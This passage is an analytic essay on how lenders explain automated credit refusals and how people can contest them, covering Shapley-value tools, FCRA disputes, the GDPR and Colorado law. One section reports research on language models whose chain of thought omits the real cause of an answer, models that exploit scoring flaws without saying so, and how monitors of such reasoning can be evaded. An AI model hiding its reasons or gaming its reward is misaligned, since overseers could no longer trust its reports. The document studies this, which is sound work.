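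### Choosing whom to compare her with

The contributions also depend on the reference profile. Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly use values at or near the best possible. They suggest that percentiles such as the median are more reasonable, and also consider using the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant.

In their example, one applicant had a predicted risk of 29.4%, and the cut-off for approval was 25%. They compared this applicant with a favourable profile whose predicted risk was only 1.6%. The procedure therefore explained a difference of 3.24 in log-odds, although a fall of about 0.22 would have been enough for approval. Most of that difference was between a barely acceptable applicant and an excellent one.

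Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the cut-off, because a notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused someone instead of approving her. This seems right, and it fits one of the two methods that the official interpretation of Regulation B gives as examples. But a simulation in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) found that a reference close to the cut-off still leaves the lender a lot of freedom.

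They compared each refused applicant with 50 applicants who had only just passed, chosen either at random or because the model treated them most like the refused applicant. Switching between these two methods changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. They had written the simulation, so they knew the true risk formula. Replacing the trained model with that formula changed the leading reason for only about 7%. The choice of comparison group therefore mattered much more than the model's mistakes, even though both groups had passed by a small margin.

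In the most extreme case Sudjianto and Burakov found, an applicant had one seriously overdue account and was using 53% of her available credit. The randomly chosen group also averaged 53%, so her credit use didn't set her apart and the overdue account was the leading reason. Everyone in the similar group had missed payments too, but they were using only 27% of their credit. Compared with them, her credit use became the leading reason, and the contribution of the overdue account fell from 1.87 to 0.61. Both results are correct calculations about the same person and the same model. The researchers say that choosing the appropriate group is a policy decision that the calculation can't settle.

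### Testing the tools lenders can buy

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023, with FinRegLab) reports the most thorough public test of commercial tools. The researchers trained several models on real US credit records from 2009 to 2017, selected 3,000 people with a predicted default risk above 10%, and treated them as refused. Five companies, and the researchers using their own versions of open-source tools, then identified the four inputs that did most to cause each refusal.

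Nobody knew the correct reasons for the refusals, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for other applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four named inputs. If those inputs explained the refusal, the model should refuse those applicants too. In the second, they changed the four inputs, generally in the person's favour, and recorded how often the model would then approve her. They repeated both tests with four inputs chosen at random.

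| How the tool chose the four inputs | Complex models: lookalikes approved | Complex models: refusals reversed | Logistic regression: lookalikes approved | Logistic regression: refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive Shapley values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, which had hundreds of inputs, the tools based on positive Shapley values did well. LIME did little better than a lender would by picking an applicant's four reasons at random.

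A small design choice could make a good method perform badly. Two other tools also calculated Shapley values but ranked them by size, regardless of whether each input had counted for or against the applicant. Such a tool can list something that helped the applicant as a reason for refusing her. With the worse of the two, the complex models approved 24% of the lookalikes.

The logistic regression results show the conflict between tests in real data. The Shapley tools did better with the lookalikes, but LIME did better at reversing refusals, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either kind of tool as more faithful. The lookalike test resembles sufficiency, because it holds the named inputs fixed and lets the rest vary, while the reversal test resembles comprehensiveness.

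Blattner and Spiess also compared the named inputs with the inputs most closely correlated with them. This is a harder test than Zest AI's, which replaced the figures behind a stated reason. On the complex models, the inputs chosen by positive Shapley values always had a larger effect than their correlated inputs, but those chosen by LIME had a larger effect only 56% of the time.

Even the good tools often disagreed. When two tools based on positive Shapley values explained the same refusal by the same complex model, they shared an average of 1.8 of the four inputs each named. Two LIME tools shared an average of 0.3. Grouping inputs of the same type raised the Shapley tools' average to about 2.3, so some of their disagreement was only about which of several similar inputs to name.

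The best tool reversed only 15% of refusals on the complex models. The reasons could still be true, since many of these people were far above the cut-off and four inputs out of hundreds can have only a small effect. But four accurate reasons may explain only a small part of a refusal.

These results probably overstate the accuracy of the notices that applicants receive. The credit bureau had hidden the names of many inputs, so the study couldn't test the last step, in which the lender turns its four inputs into standard phrases. A tool may correctly identify a recent rise in store-card balances, and the lender may then report it as "credit history". The models were also simpler than those a bank would use. FinRegLab concluded that no one tool was best for every regulatory task, so a lender has to test a tool on its own model rather than rely on the tool's general reputation.

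### When the lender has a stake in the explanation

When several explanations are defensible, a lender may choose the one that causes it the least trouble. It might cite "length of credit history", which gives an applicant little to dispute, rather than "credit utilisation", which might lead her to check her card agreement and complain.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that when the law demands an explanation, the party giving it and the party receiving it normally have opposing interests. The giver chooses the method and its settings, and the receiver usually has no single correct answer to check the result against. They conclude that tools which explain a model after the fact are unsuitable for achieving the aims of such laws. Shanklin and colleagues cite the paper for the related point that a provider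 can pick an explanation that is difficult to contest.

Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation suggests that a lender that ran both comparisons for every refusal might be able to choose between two leading reasons for about a third of its refused applicants, without lying to any of them.

The best reply is that lenders set up one procedure and apply it to everyone they refuse, so they can't easily tailor a reason to one awkward applicant. A regulator could make tailoring even harder by requiring each lender to record its tool, reference group and groupings in advance, and to keep to them. An auditor could then rerun a sample of refusals and check that the reasons match those the lender gave.

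This would stop a lender from choosing case by case, but it could still choose the procedure that produces the fewest awkward reasons overall. An auditor could detect that only by running the model with other reference groups and seeing what the lender's choice tends to hide. If "credit utilisation" was the main reason in 26% of refusals under one method and 33% under another, as in the simulation, the lender should be able to say why it prefers the first. But an auditor with that much access can also test the model directly, and so needs the lender's explanation much less. Bordt and colleagues' conclusion is therefore most convincing in the case of the applicant, who has only the letter.

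### What language models write about their own answers

A language model can produce reasons without a separate tool. Its chain of thought often looks like a record of how it reached its conclusion.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought gives the real reasons for its answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions, first plain and then with a hint pointing to a particular answer. Some hints were remarks that a professor favoured the answer, and others were hidden in the data attached to the question. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers could be fairly sure that the hint was the cause, because nothing else had changed. They then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

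The models usually didn't mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left it out tended to be longer than the ones that included it, so the omissions weren't simply due to brevity. A reader would have seen a detailed argument for the answer that omitted its actual cause.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where the models could earn a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the problem. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their chains of thought. This is more worrying for a developer than the models' failure to mention hints, because the flaw they didn't mention was in the training itself.

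The same thing could happen with a loan. Suppose a lender uses a language model to read applications, and a colleague has written "I'd turn this one down" in one of the files. The model recommends refusal and writes three careful paragraphs about credit utilisation and length of credit history. If the colleague's note changed the recommendation, those paragraphs are no more useful to the applicant than a reason code for the wrong factor.

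A good objection to generalizing from these tests is that a model can follow a simple hint without any written working, so the hint may never need to appear in the text. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such cases from tasks that a model can't do without writing out intermediate steps. On those tasks, the text is part of the computation, and a model finds it much harder to keep the important steps out of it. An overseer watching for a complicated plan, such as a break-in to another company's computers, may therefore learn more from the text than the hint experiments suggest. OpenAI's statement that its monitor would have given early warning of the Hugging Face break-in fits this view.

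But this reassurance depends on models continuing to need the text, and newer evidence suggests that they need it for fewer tasks. That evidence includes the 2026 findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, and research described by Anthropic that found a kind of workspace inside Claude holding material that doesn't appear in its output. None of this gives a new figure to compare with the 25% and 39%, which come from models that are now well out of date.

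A chain of thought is therefore better evidence when it reveals a problem than when it doesn't. The lender should investigate if a model writes that it is following the colleague's note, but learns very little about whether the note influenced the model if the text never mentions it.

### Checking a reason from outside

A person reading a model's chain of thought is in much the same position as the refused applicant. Both get the reason from the side that made the decision, and neither can tell from the text alone whether it is true. A false reason can be specific, plausible and consistent with everything else in the file.

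The causes and remedies are different, though. A lender's reasons come from a calculation that somebody chose, and an auditor can repeat it exactly and compare it with the alternatives. A language model's reasons come from the same process that produced the answer, and the text may change each time the model runs. An auditor couldn't make the text accurate by requiring the developer to fix a setting in advance. The text can also be misleading without anyone intending it, so removing incentives like the lender's wouldn't solve the problem.

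Changing the input and running the model again works in both cases. Blattner and Spiess did this with credit records, and the Anthropic researchers did it with hints. A lender worried about the colleague's note could run the file 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. If the model recommended refusal 18 times with the note and only 6 times without it, the note clearly affected its recommendations, whatever reasons the model gave.

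The researchers in the hint experiments knew what to look for because they had planted the hint, but a real reviewer doesn't have that advantage. A loan file might contain 40 items, any of which could have influenced the result. The lender could remove them one at a time, but would face the either-factor problem again. If two colleagues had each left a discouraging note and either note was enough to cause the refusal, removing only one would change nothing, so neither would seem to have affected the result. Tools that read a model's internal activity might help identify which items to remove together, though their output needs checking too.

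All of this requires access to the model, which an applicant doesn't have. She can check the figure behind a stated reason against her own records, but she can't find out whether that was the model's actual reason.

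## Do explanations lead to corrected decisions?

When a refused applicant finds a mistake in her file, someone has to correct it and then someone has to reconsider her application. In the US, these are often two different organisations, and the law puts much more pressure on the one correcting the file than on the one reconsidering the application.

### From the refusal letter to a new application

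Suppose the false $3,000 card limit is in the credit bureau's records. The lender's letter gives "credit utilisation" as the main reason and names the bureau. The applicant orders her free report, looks up her card and sees that the limit should be $9,000. A reason code helps most in this case, because she can use it to work out which entries to check.

She then disputes the entry. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the main US law on credit files, generally gives the bureau 30 days to reinvestigate, and up to 15 more if she sends further information in the meantime. Within five business days of receiving the dispute, the bureau must pass it to the card company that supplied the figure, and the company must investigate and report back. If the limit turns out to be wrong or nobody can verify it, the bureau must correct or delete it.

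The card company will normally check the limit against its own records. This works well if those records show $9,000 and the mistake happened when the company sent its data to the bureau. If the records show $3,000, the company may confirm the wrong figure unless somebody there reads the card agreement she sent with her dispute. Companies that supply data can also make mistakes on a large scale. Stewart cites, for example, a 2024 enforcement order in which the CFPB made TD Bank pay $28 million over systematically inaccurate credit reporting.

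If the bureau keeps the $3,000, she can add a short statement to her file. A loan officer might read it, but it won't change her points on a scorecard.

If she wins, her report shows 30%, and she can ask the bureau to notify any lender that received the report in the previous six months. But neither the Fair Credit Reporting Act nor the rules on refusal notices require the lender to reopen her application. Some lenders will reconsider if she calls, but otherwise she has to apply again.

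Applying again doesn't put the applicant back where she would have been without the error. With the correct limit, she would have scored 62, two points above the pass mark. But her first application left an inquiry on her credit report, and if that lowers her score by 3 points, she will score 59 on the second and the lender will refuse her again, even though the error is gone. To undo the mistake, the lender would have to rerun the first application with the limit corrected and everything else unchanged.

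The dispute process doesn't help if the lender's own clerk mistyped the limit. The bureau's report is then correct, so she has nothing to dispute. The Act lets her ask about information the lender got from another outside source, but this figure came from the lender's own staff. She can point out that the stated reason doesn't match her report, but she then depends on the lender being willing to check its file.

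### What disputes achieve

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported to Congress in December 2012 on how often credit reports contain errors and what happens when people dispute them. The study's staff helped 1,001 people review their reports from the three large bureaus and encouraged them to dispute anything that looked wrong.

About one in four participants found an error that might have affected their credit score. Four in five of those who filed disputes got some change to a report. Among all participants, one in five had an error corrected, about one in eight saw a score change as a result, and about one in 20 had a score change by more than 25 points.

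Disputing an entry often gets it changed, but more than a third of the people who got an error corrected ended up with the same scores as before. The FTC compared scores, not lending decisions, so these figures don't measure how many refusals lenders reversed.

In 2015 the FTC published a follow-up on people whose credit report disputes had not ended as they wanted. Of the 121 who took part, 84 still believed that at least one disputed entry was wrong, and 42 of those planned to give up. Some of the 42 may have been mistaken, but people who are right can give up too, and the credit bureau's records would not show the difference.

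These results are old, and they probably make the process look easier than it is, because the participants had help reading their reports and had agreed to spend time on the task. On the other hand, they had not just been refused by a lender. Refused applicants may well have more harmful errors in their files and a stronger reason to dispute them. Stewart puts the number of disputes at about 8 million a year, among 200 million Americans who use credit, but that doesn't show how many followed a refusal or led to a loan.

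The FTC's participants also didn't start from a refusal letter, so the study can't show how many people read such letters, how many understand them, or whether better wording leads to more corrections. Stewart's work has a similar gap. Stewart treats people as understanding a decision if they received an explanation that met the legal requirements, while accepting that they may not have understood it. Stewart proposes explanations that an eighth-grader could read.

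Better wording would probably help, but perhaps not by much. An applicant has to read the letter, order the report, spot the error and dispute it. The bureau then has to correct the error, and the lender has to reconsider. If four in five cases got past each of these six steps, about 26% would complete them all. A letter so clear that everyone read it would raise this to about 33%.

A lender could measure the effect. It could send half of its refused applicants a letter that says "credit utilisation" and the other half one that says "credit utilisation 90%, based on a limit of $3,000", with each person's own figures. It should count reversed decisions rather than disputes, because a more alarming letter might only lead more people to dispute correct entries. The test would have to be large. If one refusal in 200 is due to a false entry, 10,000 letters of each kind would reach only 50 people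 per group with an error to find.

### Five ways for a challenge to fail

The hypothetical applicant can get stuck at several points, and a clearer explanation would help at only some of them. Stewart sorts such failures into five types.

| What goes wrong | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | A company rejects an application and gives no reason | An explanation |
| Explanation without evidence | A lender cites "insufficient credit history", and the applicant can't check its assessment | Access to the evidence |
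| Evidence without a forum | A platform removes a post and says when, but takes no appeals | A route of appeal |
| A forum without standards | Reviewers can decide an appeal however they like | Published standards and precedents |
| Standards without remedies | A credit bureau admits an error but doesn't update the record | A duty to put things right |

A consumer can use her free credit report to check a card limit, which is often the most useful thing she could check. Stewart therefore goes too far in arguing that explanation laws deal only with opacity and that US credit law gives a consumer no way to verify what she is told. But Stewart is right that a consumer can't test whether correcting the limit would have changed the decision. If she can't see the lender's own file, she has no evidence for the explanation. And if she gets her report corrected but can't get the lender to reconsider,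 she has no remedy for the refusal, even though the bureau did everything the law requires.

### What 168 legal cases show

To see whether access to evidence matters in practice, Stewart collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 about algorithmic decisions. The cases come from 19 countries and cover hiring, housing, credit, health care, benefits, criminal justice and online platforms.

Stewart recorded how much the people bringing each case found out about the system. Full access meant they got the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or enough comparable cases to argue from. Partial access meant they saw outputs or could infer overall patterns. No access meant the system stayed opaque throughout.

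| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Of the resolved cases, 101 of the 109 with some access succeeded, compared with 1 of the 11 without. The one success without access came in California in 2021, when public outcry and pressure from legislators ended mass lockouts from a benefits system.

The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Among people with access, 34 of 36 succeeded when the organisation had given a detailed explanation, and 33 of 35 succeeded when it had given none. Four people had a detailed explanation but no access, and all four lost.

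All six cases that failed despite full access were against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post. On this account, a person bringing a challenge needs both evidence and a claim that the law recognises.

The gap between 93% and 9% can't show that access causes success. Stewart says so and lists several selection effects. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, so many people without evidence never reach a court. People who get the evidence and find nothing wrong may drop their cases. People with strong cases may also get access and then succeed, with access adding little to their chances.

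The order of events in a lawsuit could by itself produce much of the gap. In the US, the two sides generally exchange evidence only after a judge has let the case proceed. Suppose judges throw out 50 of 100 cases at the start because the claims are weak. The other 50 reach the exchange of evidence, and 45 of them end in a settlement. A researcher would record a success rate of 90% for cases with access to the other side's evidence and 0% for cases without it, even if the evidence hadn't changed any result.

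Some of the losses had little to do with evidence. Three of the ten failures without access were claims against Uber or Lyft that failed, according to Stewart's notes, because the drivers had to take their disputes to a private arbitrator. Their main obstacle was the lack of a court that would hear them, and seeing the algorithm wouldn't have changed that.

The coding also has problems. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50, and no access if their claims stayed general. Specific claims are more likely to win whatever their source, so this definition partly builds in the result. The "full access" label on the platform cases is also doubtful. In two of the six, *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the US Supreme Court ruled on the complaints, before any exchange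 of evidence, and it decided *Taamneh* without relying on Section 230.

Stewart coded all the cases alone, then coded 50 of them again after two weeks and made the same choice 94% of the time for access, 96% for outcomes and 88% for the quality of explanations. This shows that Stewart was consistent, but another researcher might have made different choices. The paper's discussion lists a case about LinkedIn salaries among those that failed despite access, but its case table records no access for that case. The number of resolved cases without access is 11 in one analysis and 13 in another. With so few of these cases, coding a handful differently could change the 9% considerably.

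A case could also count as a success without a corrected decision. Stewart counted any settlement of at least $50,000, any judgment for the plaintiff, any injunction and any formal finding by a regulator. In one case, a tutoring company paid $365,000 after US officials showed from its pattern of rejections that its hiring software screened out older applicants. That is a real success, but we can't tell from it whether any of those applicants got the job. The list even includes Amazon's decision to drop an experimental hiring tool after an internal audit.

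Lawsuits are also a poor place to look for explanations that work, because Stewart's cases include only disputes that were not settled before reaching court. If the hypothetical applicant reads "credit utilisation", finds the false credit limit and gets her loan after one phone call, she has no reason to sue.

The study supports the narrower claim that some people with good explanations still lost and that, in the few cases that allow a comparison, a detailed explanation didn't make up for a lack of evidence. Stewart's argument for a right to test the model is based on procedural fairness, so it doesn't depend on the percentages.

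Under this proposal, someone whose application was refused could ask for access within 30 days and submit up to 50 altered versions of the application. A change that turned the refusal into an approval would be grounds for an appeal, though the organisation could still justify its decision. Stewart thinks 50 queries are too few to reconstruct a model with many inputs. That is plausible for a large model, but anyone could copy the invented scorecard with 17 queries, so the limit would have to depend on the model.

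### What newer laws add

European and Colorado law now provide some of what the US credit rules leave out. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law, and Article 86 is part of the EU AI Act.

| Law | Reasons | Data | Human review | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Yes | The credit report, but not the lender's own file | No | Correction of the credit report |
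| GDPR | Yes | Yes | Yes, for fully automated decisions | Correction of data, a right to contest the decision, court action and compensation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | No | No | None in the article itself |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correction of data, with enforcement by the attorney general |

None of the four guarantees that the organisation will change its decision. They differ mainly in how much information they give a person to challenge it, and in who has to consider the challenge.

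### What CK can ask for

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) shows how an explanation can satisfy the authorities and still leave a person misinformed. The credit agency told CK, an Austrian woman, that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and gave her a score suggesting that her credit standing was very good. Yet a phone company had refused her a €10 contract because the agency had assessed her credit standing as poor.

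The Austrian court asked an expert what CK would need to check the agency's account. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. It also included other scores the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With this information, someone could work out whether the formula gave the result the agency reported.

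The Court of Justice didn't adopt this list. It held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. So if the agency's real assessment differed from the score it gave her, it has to explain the difference. If it never showed her the real assessment, she can demand it under her right of access to her data.

This addresses unfaithful reasons more directly than most explanation rules do, but CK may still be unable to check the explanation herself. The agency had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access to data when it involved a trade secret. The Court rejected that general exception. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A judge could therefore compare the explanation with the formula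 even if CK never sees the formula.

The Court also said that the main purpose of explaining a fully automated decision is to let the person it affects give her point of view and contest the result. The GDPR gives her these rights, along with a right to human intervention, when the decision is necessary for a contract or she has consented to it. If a law authorises the decision instead, that law must include suitable safeguards.

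These rules can still apply to a decision when a human is involved. Stewart notes that in a 2023 case about Schufa, the German credit bureau, the Court treated automated scoring as itself a decision. This helps explain why CK could pursue the agency in her case as well as the phone company that turned her away.

The right to the data is the most valuable part of European law for the applicant with the mistyped limit. It covers a lender's own records as well as a credit bureau's, so she could find the clerk's mistake and have it corrected. She could then contest the refusal because wrong information changed the result, which Freiesleben and colleagues regard as strong grounds for reversal.

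This may not work quickly. According to the Court of Justice's press release on CK's case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court doesn't decide the dispute itself. The case went back to a court in Vienna, which still had to decide what the agency must tell her. Even a perfect explanation would then only let her begin to challenge the refusal.

### Article 86 and its start date

The AI Act's right to an explanation can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Recital 171, in the Act's introductory text, describes decisions based "mainly" on the output of certain high-risk systems (Springlex, 2024). Annex III lists these systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Whoever uses the system must give the affected person a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

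Article 86 entitles her to an explanation, but not to the data or to have her case reconsidered. According to the recital, the explanation should give her a basis for exercising her rights, but those rights have to come from other laws, such as the GDPR. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It will probably be used mainly for decisions where a loan officer relied heavily on a model but had enough say that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't apply.

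Read literally, the right in Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. In July 2026 the European Union postponed three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. But the European Commission's *Article 86*, the official page on the provision, places the article in Chapter IX, under remedies.

But the rule that makes a system "high-risk" is in one of the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that no credit model counts as high-risk until December 2027 and that it has nothing to explain until then. The European Commission gives the same date for the obligations on Annex III systems in general. The amending law doesn't specify whether Article 86 applies to credit models before then, so an applicant can't safely rely on it until that date.

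Under the European Union's amended text, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before that date only if the design later changes significantly. This limit appears to cover Article 86 too, so a lender that kept its old scoring model unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under the Act. Developers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

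### Colorado's right to correct the data

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before most of it had any practical effect. According to the law firm Davis Polk's summary, *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, the new version drops the compulsory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. It focuses on telling people about adverse outcomes that automated systems influenced.

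This may help an individual applicant more than it seems to. An impact assessment could reveal that a lender's staff often mistype card limits, but it wouldn't correct hers. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* says that the new law gives consumers a right to request and correct inaccurate personal data used by an automated decision-making system. If the law applies to her lender's decision, that right would cover the clerk's mistake, which the federal dispute process doesn't. The news aggregator Particle.news also lists plain-language explanations and meaningful human review among the law's requirements.

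Much depends on the detailed rules. The Colorado Attorney General filed a draft on August 11, 2026, and took written comments until at least October 26. The law, which gives refused applicants new rights, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but it requires final rules first. Davis Polk notes that the start date depends on the attorney general finishing them in time.

She won't be able to enforce them in court herself either. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, another law firm's account, says that only the attorney general can bring a case, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Those penalties may be enough to make a large lender set up a proper correction procedure. They are less helpful to one person with one wrong card limit, because the attorney general has to choose which complaints to pursue. If the lender corrects the limit,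 she should ask it to rescore the original application, since a corrected file won't get her the loan by itself.
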